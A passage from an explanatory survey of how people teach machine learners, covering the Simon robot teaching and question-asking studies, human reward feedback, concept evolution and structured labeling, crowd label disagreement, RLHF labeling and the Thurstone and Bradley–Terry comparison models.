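Fourteen people alternated between the extremes and moved inward, as curriculum learning recommends. Another 14 worked along the row in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects. All three were in the group that could speak freely, and they told the robot why it could grasp each object. Khan and colleagues suspected that these participants thought they had already explained the rule. The counts for these strategies are approximate, because the researchers sorted most of the sequences by whether the first two photographs had different labels.

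### Why clear examples can teach more

Most participants said they had wanted to begin with clear examples. Khan and colleagues suggested that this could be rational, because two examples are enough only if the learner knows that only position in the row matters. A robot shown a melon and a cushion might instead infer a rule about colour or softness.

In their model, each object has several features, scaled from zero to one, and the correct rule is a threshold of 0.5 on one of them. The learner picks at random among all single-feature thresholds that fit the examples. After one positive and one negative example, any threshold between their two values fits. Let w be the gap between the examples on the relevant feature, and c the sum of their gaps on all the irrelevant ones. If the examples lie equally far from the true boundary, then

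expected error = (w × w/4 + c × 1/2) / (w + c)

A threshold on the relevant feature misclassifies w/4 of objects on average, and a threshold on an irrelevant feature misclassifies half. With no irrelevant features, c is zero and the error is w/4, so the teacher should choose examples as close to the boundary as possible. With nine irrelevant features, c averages 3. Two examples at the boundary then leave an error of about 50%, because almost every rule that fits them uses an irrelevant feature. Two examples at the extremes reduce the error to 44%.

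Later examples rule out most of the irrelevant features, so the teacher can choose pairs of examples that are closer together. With nine irrelevant features, the formulas by Khan and colleagues give a best gap of about 0.87 for the first pair, 0.65 for the second, 0.39 for the third and 0.21 for the fourth.

This narrowing resembles how the 14 people who started with both extremes taught. But the advantage of the first pair is only about six percentage points, and the model doesn't explain the other 17 people's strategies. The model also predicts that people should start at the boundary when the objects have no irrelevant features, which Khan and colleagues left for later work to test.

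### Teaching a robot what a house is

Cakmak and Thomaz used Simon, a robot that could learn, to measure how far people fall short of an ideal teacher. Participants taught it to recognise a "house" made of two paper shapes, a pink triangle above a square. The colour of the square and the size of both pieces did not matter. Cakmak and Thomaz also used Simon to study how people react to a learner's questions.

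The rule could involve any of six features: the colour, shape and size of each piece. An ideal teacher needs five examples.

| Example | Label | Possible rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Large pink triangle on a large yellow square | House | 64 |
| Small pink triangle on a small green square | House | 8 |
| Small orange triangle on a small green square | Not a house | 4 |
| Small pink circle on a small green square | Not a house | 2 |
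| Small pink triangle on a small green circle | Not a house | 1 |

The second example rules out three irrelevant features at once by changing all of them. Each of the last three examples changes one relevant feature. If a teacher changed two relevant features together, Simon could not determine which change had stopped the object from being a house.

Of 24 people who taught Simon without advice, 22 began with a house. Only six eliminated every rule except the correct one, and they needed 10.7 examples on average. Fourteen got Simon to classify every object correctly. This could happen while some wrong rules remained, because Simon followed the majority of the remaining rules.

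People were better at choosing positive examples (houses) than negative ones (things that were not houses). Most of their positive examples gave Simon new information, although only two people changed all three irrelevant features at once. Only about a third of the negative examples were as informative as they could have been.

### Whether instructions help

Cakmak and Thomaz then had 20 people teach two concepts to a simulated Simon, with extra instructions for the second. Ten were told to use as few examples as possible, which hardly changed the kinds of example they chose. The other ten received the ideal strategy in three steps. Over the first five examples, Simon's average score was 0.72 with this group and 0.52 with the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

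However, only one of these ten people taught the concept in five examples. Most could vary the houses but had trouble with the negative examples. For instance, after showing that a green piece was wrong where a yellow one belonged, they might show a pink one, which gave Simon no new information. Both groups were also less likely to finish with a single correct rule than participants had been on the first concept, when they had no special instructions. This seems to be because people trying to be brief stopped too soon.

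A larger experiment gave stronger evidence that instructions can help. In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) had 160 people teach a simulated robot to recognise types of cartoon face, such as "angry". Of the 80 people given no strategy, 17 taught the concept exactly, one of them with the fewest possible examples, even though the researchers had offered extra pay for efficient teaching. Of the 80 given step-by-step instructions, 41 taught it exactly, 17 of them with the fewest possible examples.

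Fifty-seven people reported no problems following the instructions, but only 17 followed them perfectly, so at least 40 made mistakes without realising it. The instructions were harder to follow when the faces had 16 features instead of eight. Simpler advice, to vary the positive examples and make the negative ones near misses, also improved teaching, but less than the instructions did.

These instructions depend on the learning algorithm. The near misses that help Simon could lead the learner in Khan and colleagues' model to attach the label to an irrelevant feature. Someone who doesn't know how a learner works therefore can't tell which examples will help it. Cakmak and Thomaz suggested that people supply varied positive examples and the learner ask about near misses.

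### Rewards as encouragement and guidance

People also use rewards for more than judging what the learner has just done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people trained Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake by sending it rewards between −1 and 1. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants gave mainly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, and some said they thought Sophie would learn better that way. Participants could also attach a reward to an object. The instructions described this as feedback, but 15 of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it was still empty on the shelf, apparently to tell Sophie to use it next.

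When people have other ways to teach, they seem to use feedback mostly for refinement. In *Human Natural Instruction of a Simulated Electronic Student* (2011), Kaochar, Torres Peralta and colleagues asked 12 people to teach a simulated drone to find cargo boats. They could demonstrate procedures, label examples or give feedback. A hidden person controlled the drone, so its abilities did not limit how people taught. Participants used feedback the least of the three methods, and gave 62.5% of it in the last third of the session. The group's later paper, *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011), covered 44 people and reported that teaching styles varied considerably. According to Amershi and colleagues, none of the group's participants taught by feedback alone.

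A learner that treats every reward as a plain evaluation can therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Sophie's algorithm treated a reward for the empty bowl as approval of the current situation, so it missed the advice about what to do next. Encouragement can do more harm, because it can teach an algorithm that maximises total reward to avoid the goal. Suppose 70% of a person's rewards are +1 and the rest are −1, so each action earns 0.4 on average. If reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the session, three more actions of wandering earn 1.2 on average, which is more than finishing earns. Amershi and colleagues report that Knox and Peter Stone demonstrated this effect in many learning agents.

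### Learning from a biased teacher

Developers can adapt the learner to the way people teach. Many had already built agents that consider only the immediate reward, as Knox's TAMER did, which removes any incentive to prolong a session. Knox and Stone later designed an algorithm that could use long-term human reward without avoiding the goal, and it performed better in unfamiliar situations. Thomaz and Breazeal changed Sophie's interface and algorithm to accept guidance, which significantly improved its learning. When people can give guidance separately, the algorithm also doesn't have to infer which rewards were meant as advice.

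Pairwise comparisons remove one form of the bias, because a labeler who is generous to both answers still has to choose between them. But they still don't record the reason for the choice.

A learner with an accurate model of the teacher's strategy can also learn more from each example. Zilles, Lange and colleagues (2011) showed in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* that such a learner needs only two examples to learn the kind of rule Simon learned, however many features there are. In the house task, a learner could assume that the teacher changes every irrelevant feature between the first example and the second, and conclude without any negative examples that whatever stayed the same matters.

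This works only if the assumption is right, and only two of Simon's 24 teachers gave such an example. If another teacher happened to use a large square in both houses, the learner would wrongly conclude that a house needs a large square. The teacher's strategy may also change during training, so a model of the teacher based on the first few minutes could be wrong later. Sophie's teachers gave more rewards per action as they went on, and many stopped attaching rewards to objects when this seemed to have no effect.

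Teachers with the same goal also differ in how they give feedback. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 36 people scored a robot's attempts to find three matching cards in the game Set. Nine gave partial credit for choosing cards that belonged to the solution, seven for partly following the matching rule, and 20 for both. On average, a simple formula based on these two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in a person's scores.

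Georgiou and colleagues used each person's formula to score millions of simulated moves and trained a separate model on each set of scores. The models' accuracy on new boards ranged from 3.2% to 100%, although the people had scored the robot consistently and given correct answers nearly full marks. Models based on the scores of people who knew more about machine learning were not significantly more accurate.

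The researchers could describe each person's strategy because they had chosen a game in which two factors were likely to dominate, and each person had scored 34 attempts. Scores for a written answer could depend on many more factors, so a developer would probably need far more judgments from each labeler to separate the factors' effects.

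## How people reacted to a learner's questions, 2010 to 2012

The 24 people who had taught the robot Simon what a house is then taught it three more concepts, and this time it could ask questions. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) compared the four sessions on how well Simon learned, whether people answered its questions and how they felt about them. The participants' average ratings don't support the claim that people dislike constant questions, though later papers cite the study as evidence for it.

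### Four ways of asking

Simon's table held 24 paper pieces, one for each combination of four colours, three shapes and two sizes. Placing one piece above another gives 552 (24 × 23) possible objects. Each concept depended on three of an object's six features. The teacher put two pieces in front of Simon and either labelled them or tested Simon by asking what they were.

The sessions differed in when Simon asked questions:

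- **House:** never.
- **Snowman:** after every label.
- **Alien:** when the teacher seemed to be running out of useful examples.
- **Ice cream:** when the teacher said "Simon, do you have any questions?"

In the alien session, Simon asked a question when an example taught it nothing, or once more than 80% of the possible objects could teach it nothing new. *Guided Teaching Interactions with Robots* (Cakmak, 2012) gives stricter conditions for the same experiment: two such examples in a row, or about 98% of the possible objects.

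Simon's questions were requests to swap one piece, such as "Can you replace the bottom piece with a large pink circle?" People could ignore these requests. They stopped teaching when they thought Simon had learned the concept or was no longer making progress.

The robot Simon asked its questions aloud because gestures had failed in a nine-person pilot, which Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz describe in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* (2010). In the pilot, Simon asked by pointing at a piece, looking toward a possible replacement and lighting its ears in the replacement's colour. Five of the seven people who saw these gestures did not recognise them as questions. One interpretation was that red ears meant Simon was angry.

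### Query by committee

Simon chose its questions with a method called query by committee. The committee is the version space, the set of rules that still fit the examples. Each rule accepts or rejects a given object, and the learner asks about an object that splits the rules as evenly as possible.

Chao and colleagues describe a simple case with single pieces, in which the concept is "red". After one positive example, a small red circle, seven rules are possible: red, small, circle, any two of these together, or all three.

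| Piece | Does it belong? | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Small red circle | Yes | 7 |
| Small green circle | No | 4 |
| Large red circle | Yes | 2 |
| Small red square | Yes | 1 |

The small green circle fits three of the seven rules but not the other four, so either answer rules out at least three. Asking about a large green square would be pointless because it fits none of the seven.

A teacher who knows the concept can be faster. After the second example, showing a large red square as a positive example would leave only "red", because the other three rules also require the piece to be small or a circle. The learner would not choose this piece, since a "no" would still leave three rules.

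After the first house in the house task, 64 rules are still possible. Simon could halve that number with each question that splits the remaining rules evenly, so it would need six questions, or seven labels in total, compared with five for an ideal teacher. Simon and the teacher could also reach five by sharing the work. If the teacher chose a second house that differed from the first in every irrelevant feature, eight rules would remain, and Simon could find the correct one with three questions. Suh, Zhu and Amershi analyzed a simple version of this shared approach mathematically and found that it has an advantage over letting either the teacher or the learner make all the choices, even if the teacher is no help.

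Simon's actual questions were less efficient because it could ask for only one new piece at a time. It sometimes needed two requests to reach a useful object, and the first could be about an object it already knew how to classify. The algorithm allowed for mistaken labels, as the 2017 RLHF system did. It kept the rules that fit the most examples, so one wrong answer did not permanently rule out the correct concept.

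### How well people taught with questions

The ratings in this table are averages on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | No questions | Every turn | Under conditions | On request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the concept exactly | 6 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Labels needed by those who did | 10.7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Who had control (7 = Simon) | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Difficulty (7 = hardest) | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
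| Clarity about what Simon knew | 4.1 | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Simon's apparent intelligence | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| Enjoyment | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 |

Simon learned significantly better when it could ask questions, and the three ways of asking did not differ significantly in how well it learned. If a teacher answers every question correctly, Simon will eventually have only one rule left, so constant questioning succeeds partly because of how the method is designed. The experiment also showed that people without training in machine learning answered enough questions, and answered them well enough, for the method to work.

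The questions did not save a significant amount of time. When the robot, Simon, asked nothing, people overestimated how much it had learned, which can lead them to stop teaching too early. When it asked questions, they underestimated its accuracy and kept teaching after it had nothing left to learn. One person in the pilot answered all of Simon's questions, but became sceptical when the questions stopped and tested the robot repeatedly. Cakmak and colleagues concluded that a learner also needs a way to show that it has finished learning.

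The researchers had expected people to answer more often when Simon asked less, but people answered the largest share of questions when Simon asked every turn. This was probably partly because the occasional questions were worse. The conditions for asking made Simon wait until few informative objects were left, and often none of them could be made with a single swap. Most of the questions people declined in that session could teach Simon nothing. Some people discovered this by building the requested object and testing Simon on it. People who had been choosing the examples themselves may also have been reluctant to abandon their plan when Simon asked a question.

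### Whether people disliked constant questions

*Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration* cites the Simon study as showing that constant questions make for an "undesirable interaction". In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) likewise say their earlier work showed that people do not enjoy a constant stream of questions.

Yet people rated the session with constant questions more enjoyable, on average, than the one without questions. They also rated it the easiest of the four, although the differences in difficulty were not statistically significant. They said they had a clearer idea of what Simon knew than when it asked nothing, whereas Cakmak and colleagues had suspected that constant questions would leave them with a poorer one.

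The case against constant questions rests mainly on some participants' comments. Several felt they had only a minor role, and some felt bombarded. One person found the session "really easy because I didn't have to think", which could also mean that nobody is checking what the robot has learned. In the pilot, only two people understood the gestures as questions, and both wanted a more active part in the teaching. One of them sometimes wanted to "disobey" Simon and at other times gave in out of "pity". But people whose robot asked no questions wished it would, or wished they could find out what it didn't understand.

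People seemed to like deciding when Simon could ask questions. Sixteen of the 24 preferred questions on request to questions asked under set conditions, which some found confusingly random. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time. The survey did not include a direct choice between constant questions and either alternative.

The study's design also limits what can be concluded from the ratings. The session without questions always came first, so people had more practice in the others. The researchers varied the order of the three sessions with questions, so practice is a less likely explanation for differences among those. Each way of asking was also used with only one concept, so someone who preferred questions on request may have found an ice cream easier to teach than an alien. Some participants said that the concepts differed in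 difficulty.

Practice probably doesn't explain most of the rise from six exact results to at least 20. People who taught two concepts to the simulated Simon, which asked no questions, were less likely to teach the second exactly than the first, though they had also received new instructions for the second.

The study better supports the claim that users are not oracles. Simon's teachers ignored some queries, chose their own examples and decided when to stop. A learner may therefore need to ask questions that are informative and also fit the teacher's plan. Cakmak and colleagues noted the similarity to Horvitz's principles for mixed-initiative interfaces.

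### Questions about films

Cakmak also wrote that a study of a film recommender had confirmed that constant questions can annoy people. That study was part of *Simultaneous Learning and Covering with Adversarial Noise* (2011), a mostly mathematical paper by Guillory and Bilmes. They built three websites that asked what a person wanted to watch, such as a comedy or something from the 1990s, and then recommended films from about 11,000 Netflix titles. All three sites asked questions, so the study can't show whether people would have preferred a site that asked none.

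The first site ruled out a film as soon as one answer counted against it. The second did so only after two such answers, so that a single mistake would not remove the right film. The third used more complicated rules about related genres and similar titles, and often recommended a few films before asking more questions. In 59 survey responses, people rated each site from 1 to 5.

| Statement | First site | Second site | Third site |
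|---|---|---|---|
| Useful for finding things to watch | 3.86 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Questions were easy to answer | 4.14 | 4.00 | 4.05 |
| Asked the right number of questions | 3.44 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

Several people complained that the second site asked too many questions. A site that protects against wrong answers has to ask more, because it needs more evidence before it can rule anything out. The third site scored almost as badly on the number of questions, but people did not think it asked too many. The more common complaint was that it made poor or unexpected recommendations too soon.

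Some people also wanted to answer "Maybe". This is a reasonable reply to "Do you want to watch a comedy?", but an algorithm that assumes an oracle has trouble with it. Such an algorithm can choose the question whose least helpful answer rules out the most titles. If "Maybe" is always possible and rules out nothing, no question is guaranteed to rule out any titles, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing among them. Guillory and Bilmes proposed treating "Maybe" as noise, which their method could tolerate.

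### Asking for labels, demonstrations or features

Simon's questions about houses and snowmen all asked for a label. Cakmak and Thomaz compared this kind of question with two others for a robot that learns physical skills. In a demonstration question, the robot asks the teacher to perform the action from a particular starting point. In a feature question, it asks whether some aspect of the task matters or what values that aspect can take. The examples below come from Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked.

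| Kind of question | Example | Share of questions people asked | Time for Simon to ask | Time for a person to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour salt like this?" | 14% | 14.1 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to pour salt from here?" | 4% | 7.4 seconds | 24.1 seconds |
| Feature | "Can I pour salt from any height?" | 82% | 9.6 seconds | 7.2 seconds |

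The shares come from an experiment in which 12 people watched videos of four simple tasks and asked questions before trying the tasks themselves. They averaged about 41 questions each, and 81% of the questions could be answered yes or no. People often used their hands when asking, for instance holding a block in several ways to ask whether the grip mattered.

In the second experiment, 18 people taught Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Simon asked two prepared questions about each skill. Thirteen people considered the feature questions the smartest, and 11 considered the demonstration questions the least smart. Ten found the label questions easiest to answer, but the differences in ease were not significant. Feature questions took longer to answer on average, largely because several people misunderstood one at first.

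A feature question can reveal the reason behind a label. If Simon pours cereal and the teacher says "no", the mistake could be anywhere in the movement, but the answer to a question about height applies only to height. People in the Enron email study had shown a similar interest in features when they suggested words for the classifier to use.

Yes-or-no answers can still leave out an important condition. One participant told Simon "yes" but explained in the survey that the method would work only with a full box of cereal. The experiment also could not show which kind of question helps a robot learn most, because the questions were scripted and Simon did not learn from the answers. Each kind of question was again paired with only one skill.

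### Labelers who have to answer

RLHF labelers are paid to answer the questions they receive, so the results on ignored questions don't carry over directly. Simon's teachers could ignore a pointless question, and the researchers could see when they did. A labeler who has to choose between two equally bad answers may pick one arbitrarily, and the stored comparison will look like any other unless the interface allows a tie or a comment.

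Constant questions may suit paid work better than they suited some of Simon's teachers. People found them easy, and a labeler who can't see what the model has learned has little basis for deciding when it should ask. Simon's teachers wanted some control even though the researchers had chosen the concepts, so people can want control without having a goal of their own. But those who taught a concept exactly needed only about eight to eleven labels, so the study is weak evidence of how someone would feel after hundreds of questions.

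In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested paid workers more directly. They recruited 144 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Half helped train a simulated spacecraft to land, and half worked on picture captions. Each person gave their own examples, marked examples as good or bad, chose the better of two, and selected the best part of a landing or the part of a picture that justified its caption.

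In both tasks, workers found selecting the best part the most demanding and frustrating. They were also less confident when choosing between two options than when marking one as good or bad. Workers who judged landings still preferred choosing between two, while those who judged captions preferred marking one. Each person answered only five questions of each kind, and Koppol and colleagues did not measure whether the questions people found easier produced more accurate answers.

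## How labelers' categories shift while they label, 2014 to 2017

The researchers gave Simon's teachers the definition of a house before the teaching began. But someone who labels data for their own classifier may have only a rough idea of the category, and has to settle the details when unclear examples turn up. Between 2014 and 2017, researchers measured how much people's labels change as a result, and built tools that let people postpone the difficult decisions.

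### A poster of a cat

Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, illustrated the problem with a person who sorts items into "cat" and "not cat". The first few are easy. Then a poster of a cat appears, and later some lions and blogs. The person might label the poster "cat" because it shows one, then decide after seeing the lions and blogs that only live domestic cats should count. They would then label the next poster "not cat" but leave the first one labeled "cat".

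In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named this change in a person's idea of the category "concept evolution". It differs from carelessness, in which someone knows what they mean but picks the wrong label, and from disagreement between people, since one labeler working alone can produce both poster labels.

Concept drift, a problem with a similar name, comes from changes in the data. The University of Cambridge's *IWML Lecture 5*, which draws on the 2014 paper, gives the example of a system that recommends interesting news. Events change, while the reader's idea of what is interesting may stay the same. Developers can handle drift by giving old examples less weight, but this doesn't help a labeler decide whether a poster of a cat counts as a cat.

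### Experts who labeled the same pages twice

Kulesza and colleagues asked nine machine-learning experts to label 200 web pages, then label the same pages again four weeks later. On average, the experts gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times (standard deviation 6.8 percentage points) and changed about 37 labels each.

Carelessness could explain some of these changes, but it should change about as many labels from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes". If an expert changes 36 labels, 28 in one direction and eight in the other, the expert has probably become stricter or more lenient, because carelessness alone would produce such an uneven split only about once in a thousand times. A statistical test of this kind found a significant shift for six of the nine experts.

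The test can't completely rule out carelessness. If most pages don't belong to the category and an expert makes more slips in the second session, more labels will change from "no" to "yes" than the reverse, even though the expert's idea of the category hasn't changed. An even split also doesn't prove that the other three experts had stable ideas, since someone can become stricter about posters and more lenient about blogs.

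The significance of 82% self-agreement also depends on how common the category is. An expert who labeled a random half of the pages "yes" in each session would agree with themselves 50% of the time. If they labeled a random 10% "yes" instead, agreement would rise to 82%, because most pages would get "no" in both sessions. Measures such as Cohen's kappa correct for this by comparing observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

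According to the Cambridge notes, computer scientists often check whether two people agree but seldom check whether one person judges consistently over time. This consistency gets more attention in medicine, where a clinician may assess the same patient again after a long interval and apply different criteria.

### What inconsistent labels do to measured accuracy

Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy by comparing its output with a person's labels. If that person later gives the same label to only 82% of the items, the effect on measured accuracy depends on why the labels changed.

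Suppose first that the labeler has a fixed view of every page and that the changes are random slips. There are two categories, and each label matches the labeler's view with probability a, independently of the page and of the other session. Two labels for a page agree if both match the view or both miss it, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.82

which gives a = 0.9. A model that matched the labeler's view perfectly would therefore score 90% against labels from either session. If a model is correct on a share q of pages, and its errors have nothing to do with the labeler's slips, then

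measured accuracy = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

With random slips in the labels, a model that is right 95% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time.

Now suppose the labeler makes no slips but has changed their mind about 18% of the pages. A model that learned the old category perfectly would score 100% on held-out old labels, but 82% when judged by what the labeler wants now. The test would overstate the model's accuracy, and nothing in the old data would reveal the problem.

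Real labels probably contain both kinds of change, so the 82% figure alone doesn't set a limit on measured accuracy. Developers would need to know which pages' labels changed and in which direction.

More labels can compensate for random mistakes, but not necessarily for a labeler's change of mind. If 10% of the labels on cat posters are random slips, most are still right, and a classifier with enough examples can learn the correct rule. But if someone labels 30 posters as cats, then changes their mind and labels the next 20 as not cats, a classifier that follows the majority will still classify posters as cats, because the earlier labels outnumber the later ones.

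*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) gives more recent evidence that labeling errors depend much more on what people are labeling than on who is labeling it. Its statistical model divides the variation in errors among documents, labelers and individual trials. The standard deviations were 0.74 for documents, 0.30 for labelers and 0.22 for trials, so documents account for about 80% of the combined variance.

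Labelers were also about nine times as likely to mislabel ambiguous documents as other documents. That figure is partly circular, because the researchers used patterns in the labels to identify ambiguous documents. A document on which labelers disagree tends to be counted as ambiguous and to have more labels marked as errors.

### Grouping items before deciding about them

Ordinary labeling tools ask for a final decision on each item as it appears. The structured labeling tool that Kulesza and colleagues built lets people put that decision off. In the cat example, it works as follows:

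1. The labeler puts obvious cases into groups such as "definitely cat" and "definitely not cat".
2. When the first poster appears, the labeler places it in a new group, which can sit under "yes", "no" or an undecided category, "could be".
3. The labeler names the group "cat poster" and adds later posters to it.
4. After seeing more of the data, the labeler decides whether posters count and moves the whole group to "yes" or "no".

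Labelers can also merge groups, or split one that turns out to contain different kinds of items. They can use any number of groups. The group names help them remember earlier decisions, so a poster that appears an hour later is more likely to be treated the same way as the first.

Dividing a concept into parts, as Simard and colleagues recommend in *Machine Teaching*, has the same advantage. If a teacher isn't sure whether a classifier of gardening pages should accept botanical gardens, they can give those pages their own label, then include or exclude them all with one decision, however many there are. The separate labels make the category easier for the teacher to change, though they don't help the learning algorithm.

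An assisted version of structured labeling suggests a group for each new item, writes a short summary of each group's contents, and shows similar items the labeler has not yet seen. The labeler can use these upcoming items to decide whether to create a group. A group for posters is worth creating if 40 more are coming, but a single odd page may not need one.

A patent on the method, *Structured labeling to facilitate concept evolution in machine learning*, describes several ways to choose the suggested group. One gives each word on a page a weight, which is high if the word appears often on that page but rarely in the rest of the collection. "Poster" would get a high weight on pages that sell cat posters, and "the" would get a low weight on every page. The tool can then compare the new page's weights with those of the pages in each group. The summaries can use search terms associated with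 the pages.

Two pages can use similar words and still belong in different categories for the labeler, such as a page selling cat posters and a page selling cats. A labeler who accepts every suggestion would be consistent, but partly with the tool's measure of similarity instead of their own judgment. This is a form of the anchoring that can occur when people see a learner's predictions.

### Whether structured labeling helped

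Kulesza and colleagues ran five experiments, including a controlled laboratory study that compared structured with traditional labeling. People preferred structured labeling, and with it they revised their labels more often and labeled more consistently. Differences as large as those observed in consistency, revisions and number of groups would occur by chance less than 4% of the time.

People whose idea of a category changes should revise their earlier labels, but with a traditional tool they may not remember which items are affected. The increase in revisions therefore doesn't show that people were less sure of themselves. It may explain the greater consistency, although the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more revision from that of the group names.

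Consistency is only part of label quality. A labeler who puts every poster in "cat" is consistent about posters, even if the resulting classifier fills their search results with posters they don't want. To find out whether structured labels serve the labeler's purpose better, researchers would have to train classifiers on them and ask the labelers to judge the output.

Amershi's account of the study includes no figures for speed, but creating and naming groups takes some extra time. If, hypothetically, choosing a group added three seconds to each of 200 pages, labeling would take ten minutes longer. Without groups, a labeler who changed their mind about posters would have to look through all 200 pages again, which would take nearly 17 minutes at five seconds each. A single change of mind would therefore justify the groups. If the labeler already understood the category well, most of the ten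 minutes would be wasted.

Amershi suggests also using the groups after training, to measure the classifier's accuracy on each kind of item. A classifier that is right 95% of the time overall might be right about only half of the posters, and the person who made the "cat poster" group could see this immediately.

### Why voting and screening don't solve it

Companies that need many labels often hire crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. To guard against mistakes, they commonly ask several workers about each item and keep the majority's answer. If three workers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

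Majority voting works for slips, but not for an unclear category. Suppose 60% of workers think a poster of a cat counts as a cat, while the person who ordered the labels thinks it doesn't. With three workers per poster, the majority will accept about 65% of such posters, so similar posters will get different labels depending on which workers see them. With 15 workers per poster, the majority will accept about 79%. The labels become more consistent, but more of them are wrong for the person who ordered them.

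Screening workers has a similar weakness. An employer can mix in items with known answers and reject workers who get them wrong. If one of those items is a poster of a cat, a careful worker who reasonably disagrees with the employer about whether it counts as a cat will fail the test. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) argues that screening is ineffective against such disagreements and can lead employers to reject honest work.

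Better instructions can cover the posters, lions and blogs only if the writer foresees them, but the expert study suggests that people often don't discover such cases until they look at the data. Chang and colleagues found that writing complete guidelines is often impractical, even for categories that seem simple.

### Using disagreement to find unclear cases

Revolt, Chang and colleagues' system, treats disagreement among crowdworkers as a sign that someone may need to decide what a category includes. Workers first label the items, and Revolt accepts the labels they agree on. When they disagree about an item, they explain their choices, read one another's explanations, and sort the disputed items into named groups. One worker might write that a poster shows a cat and another that it is only a piece of paper, and both could then file it under "pictures of cats". The person who requested the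 labels decides later whether that group belongs in the category.

In experiments, Revolt produced high-quality labels without detailed guidelines, but it cost more than ordinary crowd labeling because workers also had to explain the disputed items and sort them into groups. Using the same groups for several projects can offset some of this cost. A photo library could count the group "pictures of cats" as cats and a pet adoption site could exclude it, and neither would have to pay for new labels. Chang and colleagues also tested a version in which workers did not collaborate, which gave less accurate labels at a higher cost.

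Revolt can find an unclear case only if the workers disagree about it. With three independent workers and the 60% split above, all three will accept about 22% of the posters and all three will reject about 6%, so more than a quarter of the posters would get a label without discussion. The person who ordered the labels could search for these posters once they knew that posters were a problem. But Revolt would never flag a case that every worker reads the same way if that person intended something different.

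Workers can also disagree for reasons other than an unclear category. They may hold definite but different opinions, or they may all find the item hard to judge. Ordinary ratings and comparisons often mix these two causes together. In *Goldilocks*, Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021) developed a way to collect ratings that separates them.

The person who receives the labels may need help too. *DynamicLabels* (Park et al., 2024) let machine-learning practitioners revise their categories using labels that crowdworkers suggested. In a study with 16 people and two datasets, the crowd's feedback helped practitioners notice conflicts and edge cases they could have overlooked.

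RLHF labelers face the same difficulty when they decide what makes one answer better than another. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, reports that even its authors struggled to label summaries consistently because they had to weigh several qualities against each other. The paper says that averaging more labels would not solve all the practical problems, and suggests asking people to describe a summary's faults or propose a correction. Labelers who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real.

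When a comparison records only the winning answer, developers have no equivalent of the "cat poster" group. If they decide halfway through a project that labelers should stop rewarding hedged answers, they have to find the affected comparisons and collect new judgments. Labelers' standards can also shift without such a decision. Researchers later described this "criteria drift" in people evaluating language models.

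## Whether people compare better than they rate

A labeler who becomes stricter during a project will give later summaries lower scores than earlier ones of the same quality. If the labeler instead picks the better of two summaries, the stricter standard applies to both and may not change the choice. Psychologists have turned such choices into scores since the 1920s. In later experiments with search results, people agreed more about which of two pages was better than about what grade each deserved. But comparing isn't always faster, and it leaves out some of the information in a grade.

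### From varying impressions to a scale

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, proposed measuring the excellence of handwriting, for which there is no instrument, by having people choose between specimens. Someone who compares the same two specimens many times won't always choose the same one. Thurstone supposed that a specimen makes a slightly different impression each time, and that these impressions form a bell curve around a typical value. If two specimens are close in quality, their curves overlap and the person often chooses the worse one. How often the person chooses the better one therefore shows how far apart they are.

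In the simplest version, all the curves have the same width, which serves as the unit of measurement. If A wins a share p of the comparisons, then

distance from B to A = 1.41 × z

where z is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. For a share of 75%, z is 0.67 and the distance is about 0.95.

Thurstone later called this unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*, but noted that the method allows consistency checks. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, A should beat C about 91% of the time. If the observed share is far from 91%, a single scale doesn't describe the judgments well.

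Pooling several people's judgments requires a further assumption, which Thurstone thought safe unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of a specimen.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a similar model in 1952. Bradley's interest came from taste tests, where people judge more easily and tire less if they have only a few samples at a time, as Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons*. The model gives each item a positive number, its worth w:

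P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The score r is the natural logarithm of w. The right-hand side is the logistic formula that RLHF developers use for reward models. Under this formula, an item that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison.

Ernst Zermelo used this formula to rate chess players in the late 1920s, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it independently, according to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*. One of the paper's derivations starts from the requirement that odds multiply. If A beats B three times for every loss, and B does the same against C, then A should beat C nine times for every loss, or 90% of the time. Thurstone's model gives 91% here, and the two models usually fit data about equally well.

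### Fitting scores to three roasts

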